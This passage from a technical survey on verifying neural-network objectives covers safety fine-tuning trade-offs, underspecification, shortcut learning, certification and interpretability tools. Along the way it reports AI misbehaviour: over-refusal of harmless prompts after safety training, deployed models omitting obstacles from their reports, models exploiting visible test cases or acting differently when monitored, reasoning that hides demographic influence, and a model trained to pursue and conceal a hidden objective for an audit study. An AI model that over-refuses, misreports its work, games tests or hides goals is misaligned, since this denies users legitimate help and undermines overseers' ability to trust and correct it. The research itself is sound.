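| Shared | −0.500 | −0.039 |
| Random neurons, for comparison with the shared ones | 0.375 | 0.088 |
| On one list only | 0.375 | 0.029 |
| Random neurons, for comparison with those on one list | 0.000 | 0.019 |

If every patch had some effect, a score of −0.5 on harmlessness tests means that the effects were opposite about three times as often as they agreed. On helpfulness tests, the split between opposite and matching effects was almost even. The measure is noisy, since the two sets of random neurons scored 0.375 and 0 on the same harmlessness tests.

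This is reasonable evidence that the shared neurons account for much of the disagreement about refusals. It is weaker evidence for the explanation Tanwar and Atanasova favour, that sharing these neurons causes the mixed models' lower accuracy. The single-objective models nearly always disagree about refusals, so copying any neurons that strongly affect the score could push the mixed model in opposite directions. A neuron can also help represent several features at once (superposition), so two objectives can share a neuron without sharing a feature. As a next step, Tanwar and Atanasova suggest training a mixed model to use separate neurons for each objective. Checking whether its accuracy improves would test their explanation.

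### Protecting reasoning from the safety gradient

Sun and colleagues designed SAVeR² to remove the safety tax during fine-tuning of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Another language model grades each response to a harmful prompt on four points: whether the working assesses the request's safety, whether the whole response is free of harmful content, whether the working and the answer agree, and whether the answer offers safe and useful advice.

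Each training step computes one gradient for the safety loss and another for the reasoning loss. If they conflict, training applies PCGrad's projection to the safety gradient only, so reasoning has priority and a small safety step no longer raises the reasoning loss. Larger steps can still raise it, and Sun and colleagues prove only that the total increase stays below a bound that grows with the squares of the step sizes.

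The method also drops the reasoning examples that conflict most with the safety gradient, so that the projection removes less of that gradient. The projection then protects only the reasoning measured by the remaining examples, and those examples may not cover the skills most at risk.

In a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion weights, the average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while the average on general tests fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. Most scores hardly changed, but the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Without the projection and the selection of examples, it fell to 32.5%. The percentages fit a test of 166 problems, which would mean the model solved only two more problems with these two steps. They helped more on a mathematics test, where the model scored 93.1% with them and 90.6% without. For the versions with 1.5 and 14 billion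 weights, the average on general tests did not fall.

The main drawback of SAVeR² training is over-refusal. The original 7-billion-weight model refused 4.7% of harmless prompts, averaged over three tests. After SAVeR² training, it refused 47.7%. Adding harmless prompts to the training data, with rewards for answering them, lowered this to 22.3% but also reduced the average on two safety tests from 99.0% to 96.1%. The headline safety results match those of the version that refused nearly half of the harmless prompts. SAVeR² therefore mostly protects reasoning, but at this size much of the trade-off is instead between safety and answering harmless prompts.

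### Different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

Over-refusal is unsurprising if the reward measures only safety, because a refusal is nearly always safe. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, therefore use a different reward for each kind of prompt. Their method, Beacon, scores every response for safety (s), usefulness (u) and honesty (h). The reward is

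- s for a harmful prompt
- the smaller of s and (s + u + h)/3 for a harmless prompt.

Suppose a refusal of a harmless request scores 1.0 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.7 for honesty, while a good answer scores 0.9 on all three. A reward for safety alone gives the refusal the higher score (1.0 against 0.9), whereas Beacon's reward gives the answer the higher score (0.9 against 0.6). On harmless prompts, a KL term also keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

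Beacon also fixes a fault in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each one according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. If all the answers are equally unsafe, they score the same and the model learns nothing from them. With eight answers and a 5% chance that each is safe, only 34% of groups contain both safe and unsafe answers. Beacon therefore also trains on prepared safe responses to harmful prompts.

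Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, refused 14.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts when trained with Beacon without the category rewards or the KL term. Adding only the rewards lowered this to 6.6%, adding only the KL term lowered it to 7.8%, and adding both lowered it to 1.2%. The original model refused 0.4%. On WildJailbreak, a test with disguised harmful requests, the share of harmful responses fell from 38.4% to 2.0%.

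Average reasoning accuracy rose from 76.1% to 80.6% after safety training. Much of the gain came from one science test, GPQA, where all the other safety methods in the main comparison also raised scores by at least 7 points, including one that simply trains the model to refuse. The category rewards are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain.

Chen and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model that Sun and colleagues used. The table compares the two methods and includes each team's own measurement of the original model.

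| Version | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | Harmful responses, StrongREJECT | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, measured by Sun and colleagues | 46.8% | 49.8% | 3.0% |
| SAVeR², without harmless training prompts | 1.6% | 0.4% | 42.0% |
| SAVeR², with harmless training prompts | 4.4% | 3.5% | 10.0% |
| Original, measured by Chen and colleagues | 53.2% | 63.6% | 1.2% |
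| Beacon | 16.8% | 16.9% | 0.4% |

The teams' tests differ, as the two rows for the original model show, so small differences between the methods' results mean little. SAVeR² gave fewer harmful responses, but Beacon refused fewer harmless prompts, so neither method appears better on every measure. Beacon improved on the original model in all three columns, so at least part of the original trade-off was avoidable.

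Beacon's low refusal rate was measured only on XSTest, and it might be higher on harder prompts. SAVeR² with harmless training prompts had a refusal rate of 10% on XSTest but 39% on another test, FalseReject. Category rewards also require someone to label each training prompt as harmful or harmless. When a request is ambiguous, such as a question about the lethal dose of a medicine, that label determines the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

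### A deployed case

A new version of a deployed model can also improve on one behaviour and get worse on another. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

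An average over all the tests could hide this change. A user who receives a report that looks finished may also not notice that the model never found one of the files. The results don't show that reducing improper actions caused the omissions, since the new models could differ from the old one in many other ways. OpenAI found that adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The models can often report an obstacle when told to, which suggests this fault is largely avoidable.

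## Can test scores show that an objective is met?

OpenAI noticed the unreported obstacles because its tests covered them. A fault that no test covers is harder to find, which is a reason to examine the network itself. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. An objective concerns every input the network will meet, but a test contains only some of them.
2. Networks with equal test scores can compute their answers differently.
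3. These differences can change their behaviour on inputs outside the test.
4. Evidence from inside a network can reveal such differences.

If all four claims are true, good scores may not be enough to show that a network meets an objective. It doesn't follow that examining the network's internals would be enough, or that nothing else would help.

Testing only a sample of applicants is a small problem in itself. If the bank tests 10,000 randomly chosen applicants and finds no serious errors, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3 in 10,000. But that limit holds only while new applicants come from the same population as the tested ones. If a recession changes who applies, the test no longer puts any limit on the rate.

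### Equal scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. The paper illustrates this with a simulated epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. If the growth rate is 0.3, then β = 0.5 with D = 5 fits the early records as well as β = 0.4 with D = 10. But the standard epidemic model predicts that 23% of the population will be infectious at the peak if D is 5, and 40% if D is 10.

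To look for the same problem in neural networks, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. The table shows each group's average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies in percentage points. The four kinds of altered photograph use the benchmark's highest intensity of alteration.

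| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. Ordinary accuracy was little help in choosing between the copies, because its correlation with accuracy on the altered photographs was too weak to distinguish from zero. But every copy did badly on pixelated photographs, so there was no robust copy to choose. On some other tests the copies barely differed. Networks with equal scores can therefore behave differently, but how much they differ depends on how the input is changed.

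D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to decide whom a pronoun refers to. All had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%, but their reliance on gender stereotypes varied more. To measure it, the researchers used sentences whose context settles the answer regardless of gender, and tested how much a pronoun's gender changed each model's tendency to link it to a profession. Across the models, the correlation between this effect and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

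Their medical results are mixed. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test, and chance would not easily explain the difference. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied unusually on only one of four skin types, which is weak evidence given four comparisons.

Safety training doesn't remove the effect. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 models the same kind of safety training and found that which harmful prompts a model failed to refuse depended more on its particular pretraining run than on its pretraining data. Their largest models had only a billion weights, and the effect might be smaller in larger models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer,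 Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of larger models with different seeds become more alike late in training, while those of smaller models never do.

Models can behave similarly even when their internals differ. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compares small language models that differ only in their random seed. The models learned to interpret ambiguous words at a similar pace, but the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that mattered most were in different layers.

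*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case of two networks that produce the same outputs but represent them differently. Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so a single picture shows its output for every possible input. An evolutionary search had produced one network, which draws a skull, and Kumar and colleagues trained the other by gradient descent to draw the same picture. The evolved network represented each part of the image in a fairly orderly way, while the trained one split single concepts into disconnected pieces. No test of outputs could tell the two apart, but changing their weights made the evolved network's picture vary in more meaningful ways than the trained one's. Kumar and colleagues expect such differences to matter when a network learns something new, but their evidence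 comes from toy networks. The difference would be harmless for an objective that concerns only the outputs of a finished network.

### A classifier that relied on a watermark

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was an older type of model that applies a linear classifier to statistics about small patches of the image. Their scores for finding horses were almost equal, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older model.

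The researchers then made attribution maps by working backwards through each model and dividing its output among the pixels. The neural network's maps highlighted horses and riders, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright watermark. Removing the watermark from a horse photograph stopped the older model from recognising the horse but hardly affected the neural network. When the researchers pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car, the older model classified the picture as a horse.

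The watermark can't explain the whole score, because most horse photographs don't have one. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped similar maps and found that the older model also relied on riders and wooden hurdles. The grouping also showed that the neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding that made their photographs square. The researchers had missed this fault when looking at the network's maps one by one.

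Neural networks can learn the watermark too. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports that the watermark was highly relevant to a standard network's decision about a horse photograph. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a similar effect in a network that treated horses as anomalies.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found the same kind of fault in networks that many developers build on. They built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a network pretrained on medical images, and its test accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. The X-rays came from two collections. The classifier was right about every scan in the larger one, which had no COVID-19 cases, but in the other it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without the disease. Attribution maps showed that PubMedCLIP treated scans as similar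 because of text printed on them. In a separate test, adding a logo to every photograph of a truck lowered the accuracy of a classifier built on the general-purpose network CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%.

### Would broader tests find the same faults?

D'Amour and colleagues found all these differences without examining the networks' internals. In their stress tests, they compared results for subgroups, used inputs from a new source, or changed one detail of an input and checked whether the answer changed. Any of these tests could have exposed the watermark, and editing two photographs takes minutes. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for each behaviour that the application requires.

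The difficulty is knowing what to test. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organizers and entrants of the competition that used the horse photographs overlooked the watermark for years, although a map of a single test image could reveal the problem. Kauffmann and colleagues similarly point out that comparing the two X-ray collections requires knowing where each scan came from, while their maps can be made without that information.

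Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude from the long delay in finding the watermark that analysing a model by observation doesn't work. But the delay may only show that nobody looked. LIME, which uses only a model's outputs, might have found the watermark too. The case is therefore good evidence that explaining individual decisions is useful, but weaker evidence that the explanation has to come from inside the model.

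Developers can also train several copies and count how often they disagree. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs of the objects in ObjectNet and on 50.9% of the images in ObjectNet itself. This check needs no correct labels, but it can't detect a shortcut that every copy learns.

More testing helps less if a model behaves differently during tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes cases in which language models exploited visible test cases instead of completing the task. It also describes experiments that check whether models change their behaviour when monitored. The bank's loan classifier has no comparable way to recognise a test, so the case for examining a model's internals is stronger for language models.

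### Proofs that cover every input in a set

Formal certification replaces sampling with a proof. Suppose the bank approves an applicant if the score 2a − b + 0.5 is above zero, and an applicant with a = 1 and b = 1 scores 1.5. If each input can change by up to 0.2, the score is lowest when a = 0.8 and b = 1.2:

2 × 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.9.

The score is therefore at least 0.9 for all of the infinitely many allowed changes, and none of them can turn the approval into a refusal.

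A verifier can compute such limits one layer at a time in a network with several layers, but the limits become loose. Suppose two neurons both output a, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the score is their difference plus 0.1. The true score is always 0.1. A verifier that treats the neurons separately subtracts the highest value of one from the lowest value of the other and gets a lower limit of 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.1 = −0.3, which is too low to prove that the score is positive. If it divides the range of a into five equal parts, the lower limit in each part is 0.1 − 0.08 = 0.02, and the proof succeeds. But dividing the range of each of k inputs into five parts gives 5ᵏ combinations, too many to check for an image with thousands of inputs. The leading tools therefore track how neurons depend on one another and split the problem only where necessary.

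*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) tested seven tools. The classifiers for CIFAR-100 had up to 3.8 million weights, and the vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had at most 76,000. One network had 138 million weights, but some of the questions about it concerned changes to a single pixel. The winning tool settled 2,575 questions in the main track, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. Even these tools need checking, because the runner-up gave five answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and rounding differences between computers sometimes decided whether a counterexample worked.

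Networks trained to be easy to certify were still small in 2026. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), like other recent work, uses networks with seven layers. Its main metric is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which a verifier proves that the network answers correctly under every allowed change. Robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack.

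Randomised smoothing can handle larger networks because it uses only their outputs. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common answer. If that answer's probability is at least p, no change with an ordinary length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter it, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses σ = 0.25, so a p of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32. The value of p comes from sampling, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which that paper sets at 0.1%. It also applies to the vote and not to the network's answer on a single input.

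*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists certified accuracies of 45.0% at a radius of 1 and 28.0% at a radius of 2 for a smoothed ImageNet classifier. A radius of 1 is small. If the change is spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 numbers in a typical ImageNet input, each colour value can change by less than one of its 255 steps.

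Certification can use a network's weights without anyone having to understand them, so it is an alternative to both testing and interpretability. But it covers only the input changes that someone specified in advance. A classifier could rely on a watermark and still be certified against tiny changes to each pixel, because adding a watermark is a much larger change.

### What would verify each objective

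How much looking inside could add depends on what the objective claims.

| Objective | What the claim covers | What would verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Small and fast | The network and its hardware | Direct measurement |
| Accurate | Average results in a population | A representative sample with true outcomes |
| Equal approval rates | Average outputs in a population | A large enough sample of each group |
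| Robust | Every allowed change to an input | A certificate for each input |
| Harmless | Any request in any context | No agreed procedure |

To measure the parity gap precisely, the bank mainly needs enough applicants. With 1,000 from each group and approval rates near 50%, the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points, and with 10,000 from each group it is about 1.4 points. Knowing how the network reaches its decisions wouldn't make this measurement more precise, though it might help predict whether the gap will change with a new population. If the bank compresses the network, it has to measure the gap again.

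A parity gap doesn't show whether a particular refusal depends on biased records. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) look for a few training labels that would change a network's prediction about one person if they were altered and the network retrained. They found such labels for people near the decision threshold and far from it. This evidence comes from the training data, which a test of the finished network doesn't examine. A changed prediction doesn't prove bias, though, because the original labels may have been correct.

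A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, as the networks with misleading gradients showed. Certification could determine whether a network is robust at each tested input, but the most accurate robust networks are often too large to certify. Internal evidence might help explain why a network resists attacks, but it could replace a proof only if it covered every allowed change to the input.

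Harmlessness is the hardest objective to verify because a proof needs an exact set of inputs and an exact condition on the outputs, and harmlessness is hard to specify that way. The competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe included networks that classify sentences, some of which recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. Each sentence was summarised as 30 numbers, and the tools proved statements about inputs in which each number stayed within a set range. A new wording can fall outside those ranges, so even this narrow requirement has no proof that covers every way of asking.

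Ulurmak and Kurban found no comprehensive safety test that developers apply consistently across leading language models. Developers use different kinds of attack, judges and numbers of attempts. The number of attempts alone can change the result. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 1% of the time, a single attempt will probably miss this, but 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. Evidence from inside the model could help most here, for example by revealing a harmful tendency that no tested prompt brings out. But Ulurmak and Kurban want researchers to validate internal indicators before anyone uses them as safety metrics.

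## What interpretability tools can show about an objective

Whether an internal indicator can serve as a safety metric depends on what the tool behind it measures. An attribution map estimates which parts of one input influenced one output. A probe tests whether a network's activations contain particular information, and a sparse autoencoder searches them for properties not specified in advance. Testing whether the network uses the information in its activations requires an intervention, which means changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output.

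### Attribution maps

LIME explains a network's decision about one image in four steps:

1. Divide the image into patches and make many copies, each with a random selection of patches blanked out.
2. Record the network's output for each copy.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the output from the patches present, usually giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.
4. Use each patch's coefficient as its score.

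Grad-CAM uses the network's internals. A convolutional network, a common kind of image classifier, computes a stack of grids called channels, each of which records where some pattern appears in the image. If Aₖ(i, j) is the value of channel k at position (i, j), and y is the score for the class in question, Grad-CAM computes

αₖ = average over all positions of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map(i, j) = max(0, α₁A₁(i, j) + α₂A₂(i, j) + …).

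A position gets a high score if the channels that raise the class score are active there.

Maps like these can reveal that a classifier reached its accuracy through a shortcut, as with the watermark on the horse photographs. But they can fail to show how the network combines the evidence. Suppose an image has only two patches, a horse and a watermark, and LIME gives equal weight to all four combinations of shown and hidden patches. If either patch is enough for the network to answer "horse", the output averages 1 with the watermark and 0.5 without it, so the watermark scores the difference, 0.5. If the network needs both patches, the output averages 0.5 with the watermark and 0 without it, so the watermark still scores 0.5. The horse patch also scores 0.5 in both cases, so the two maps are identical, but only the network that needs just one patch would classify a watermarked car as a horse.

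A map can also look convincing while hardly depending on the network. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a randomisation test for this, which involves making a map, replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers, and making the map again. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, cite that work for the rule that a method explains nothing about a network if its output stays the same after the weights are randomised. A method that mostly traces the outlines of objects fails, because it produces much the same map of a horse whatever the network has learned. Grad-CAM passed in the 2018 experiments, but Guided Grad-CAM, a variant with sharper maps, did not. Passing is only a minimum requirement, as LIME shows. Its scores come from the network's outputs, so random weights would normally change them, but it still couldn't tell apart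 the two networks in the example.

Even an accurate map of which parts of an input influenced a model doesn't show what the model responded to in those parts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of the word "Socrates" in an argument about mortality. A high score for the word could mean that a language model is responding to the name, to its role in the argument or just to the capital letter. Similarly, if a hiring model's map highlights a candidate's first name, the employer can't tell from the map whether the model used the name to infer the candidate's sex.

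### Probes

To build a probe, the developer runs the finished network on labelled examples, records the activations h at some layer, and trains a small classifier, such as σ(w·h + b), to predict the label from h. If the probe does better than chance on new examples, the activations contain information about the label.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used probes to check a popular way of training for fairness. They call a protected attribute, such as race, "leaked" if some classifier can predict it from the activations better than chance, and "guarded" otherwise. Guarding an attribute guarantees demographic parity, at least for groups of equal size. If a network approves two such groups at rates that differ by g, someone can guess each person's group from the decision alone and be right with probability 1/2 + g/2. The decision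 depends only on the activations, so if no classifier can use them to beat 1/2, g must be zero.

To guard an attribute, the training they tested adds an adversary, a second classifier that tries to predict the attribute z from the activations. The adversary minimises its own loss, L(adv(h), z), while the main network minimises

L(c(h), y) − λL(adv(h), z),

where c(h) is its prediction for the task and y is the right answer. The main network therefore learns activations that are useful for the task and useless to the adversary.

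Elazar and Goldberg trained networks on about 160,000 Twitter messages each. One task was to predict whether an emoji removed from a message was positive or negative, and the other whether the message had mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that guessing an attribute would be right half the time. After training, they discarded the adversary and trained a new probe with the same design on the same messages. The table shows how often the probe was right.

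| Task | Attribute | After ordinary training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's own accuracy had stayed close to 50%, so a developer who watched only the training run would have thought the attributes were gone. The new probe probably does better because the main network only has to defeat the current adversary, which must keep adapting to activations that change at every step, while the probe trains on fixed activations. The TRADES networks with misleading gradients similarly defeated the training attack without becoming robust. Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once, which reduced the leak but never eliminated it.

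A probe that fails therefore proves little, because a different probe might succeed. If no probe could exceed 56% accuracy, the parity gap could be at most 12 points, but nobody knows whether that limit holds. The probe for race in the emoji task reached 59.7% on new messages.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a loan classifier's last layer has two activations, s for evidence of repayment and g for the applicant's sex, and its score is 1 × s + 0 × g. A probe can read the applicant's sex perfectly from g, although g has no effect on any decision. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that text classifiers "likely condition on" the attributes that leak, but their probes alone can't establish this. When they made race useful for the emoji task, by pairing each group with one answer 80% of the time, the probe's accuracy after ordinary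 training rose from 64.5% to 73.5%. This rise makes it more plausible that the network was using race, but someone would have to change the activations and see whether the predictions change to find out.

One reason to keep probes simple is that a large, powerful probe can compute a property that the network itself never computes. This is possible because the first layers of a network often preserve nearly everything in the input.

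### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can look only for a property that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites the activations h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·(h − b) + cᵢ)

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ.

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, and m is much larger than the number of activations in the layer. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping most strengths at zero. The large number of features is meant to undo superposition by giving each overlapping feature its own direction. A person or a language model then names each feature by examining the texts on which it is strongest.

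Training rewards only sparse and accurate reconstruction, so it does not require the features to be readable, as Šekrst and Geld point out. A feature's name can also describe something that merely tends to occur with what the feature responds to.

A feature with an accurate name may still fail to activate on many texts that fit the name. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write ten new texts similar to those that activated each feature, and counted how many of the new texts also activated it. Of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. People compared 62 of the new texts that had not activated their feature with the originals and judged 79% of them indistinguishable, close to the 83% for texts that had activated it, so poor imitation by the language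 model does not explain the failures.

The problem may be more common than measured, because Tian and colleagues had already excluded about 80% of the features they sampled as too rare or too unreliable on shortened texts. One known cause is the pressure for sparsity. If a feature for algebra is active, training can make the representation slightly sparser by leaving the feature for mathematics at zero. Average sensitivity was also worse with longer lists of features. A developer who monitors a feature named "harmful requests" therefore can't assume that a request is harmless when the feature is inactive.

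Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found that the features that contribute most to the activations are harder to interpret than the rest and more often nearly duplicate each other. Averaging over all features obscures this because it gives a feature that is almost never active the same weight as one that is always active.

If the developer can label a property, a simple probe should usually detect it better than a sparse autoencoder feature. A feature's strength is a linear function of the activations, cut off at zero, so detecting a property with one feature amounts to using one fixed linear probe. Training a probe on labels can produce any direction, including that one, so with enough examples the trained probe should do at least as well on similar inputs. A sparse autoencoder's advantage is that it might reveal a property nobody thought to label.

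Some researchers doubt that the extra network is needed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of a well-known image classifier made sense. Cammarata finds that 99% to 100% do after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. The essay calls its argument a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, researchers still need to check the names they give neurons in the same way as the names they give features.

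### Interventions

Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature as its name suggests by changing the feature and seeing whether the output changes to match. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature that seemed to represent Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed this feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". This suggests that the model was using the Texas feature, because the swap should have made no difference if the feature had been unused.

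The features in this experiment belonged to a substitute network, trained to imitate the original model with more readable parts. The researchers measured the effect in the original model, so the check is fairly independent of the substitute. But the check takes a lot of human work for each prompt.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) tests an intervention on more suspicious behaviour. The researchers gave two language models small add-ons that made them promote a fictional dessert, defend Ptolemy's astronomy or insert praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the part of the activations that a set of reference models could not account for. Suppressing the features that stood out reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of the relevant answers to none. The behaviour was absent on unrelated prompts both before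 and after the suppression, so its absence there doesn't show that the models' other abilities were unharmed.

Interventions can give both false positives and false negatives about whether a network uses a feature. A large change to the activations may damage the whole computation, so the output changes for reasons unrelated to what the feature is named for. This was the problem with the ablated reward models, whose accuracy mostly moved towards chance. A change may also have no effect because the network can reach the same answer another way. In the network that accepts either a horse or a watermark, removing the watermark feature from a horse photograph doesn't change the output, even though the network uses that feature.

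### Repairing a hiring model

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used an intervention to make language models treat job candidates equally. They gave the models real résumés from information technology and asked whether to invite each candidate to an interview. They varied only the name on each résumé, to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and measured bias as the difference between the groups' interview rates. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the results are averaged over the four.

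The instructions worked in the simple setting that earlier studies had used. The four open models tested (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3) all had a racial bias of about 2 percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, Mistral Small's bias rose to 11 points. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed biases of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any test was 12 points, and the gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

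The bias disappeared when the commercial models had to write out their reasoning before answering, but it came back when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no case where a model gave race or gender as a reason. They also looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. The model did not acknowledge this in its reasoning for any of them.

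Their repair changes the activations while the model reads a résumé. For each attribute and each layer, it works like this:

1. Run the model on artificial texts about people from each group, and average the activations for each group to get m₊ and m₋.
2. Divide each number in m₊ − m₋ by that activation's standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction u.
3. Compute the midpoint between the groups along u, b = (m₊·u + m₋·u)/2.
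4. When the model reads a résumé, replace every vector of activations v with v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose a layer has two activations, u is (0.6, 0.8), and the groups' averages lie at 3 and 1 along u, so b is 2. A résumé with activations (4, 2) lies at 4 along u. The edit subtracts 2u and gives (2.8, 0.4), which lies at 2. After the edit, every résumé has the same value along u, so later layers can't use that value to tell the groups apart.

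The edit may leave some trace of the attribute. The division in step 2 usually makes u point in a slightly different direction from m₊ − m₋, so the groups' averages can still differ in other directions, where a new probe might find the attribute. Karvonen and Marks aim only to neutralise the attribute's influence on the decisions. They moved the value to the midpoint because setting it to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

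The edit needs access to the activations, so it was tested on the open models. The remaining bias was usually under 1 point and always under 2.5 points. The table shows the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Score before the edit | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 0.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 3.7 |

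In settings where the models were already unbiased, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points, so the models stayed about as selective as before. The edit barely reduced general ability in two of the models but reduced it noticeably in the smallest.

The edit also worked when the résumés had no names. Karvonen and Marks added an affiliation with either a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or a comparable, mostly White university. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. The edit removed most of this bias, using directions that came from other texts that stated race or implied it with a name. This is fairly good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college, since an edit aimed at race should have little effect on a preference for, say, a college's teaching.

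But Karvonen and Marks found the bias through ordinary testing, not interpretability, by comparing decisions on matched résumés and adding context until a gap appeared. A probe might not have helped, because the names were also present in the simple setting, where decisions were unbiased, and it could probably have detected race and gender from the activations in both settings. The internal directions made the repair possible, and testing on matched résumés then showed that it had worked. An employer with a different prompt or kind of job would have to run that test again.

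### Audits with a planted answer

Researchers test whether interpretability tools help with detection by planting a fault in a model and asking someone else to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models and conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three teams found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only chat with the model, did not find it.

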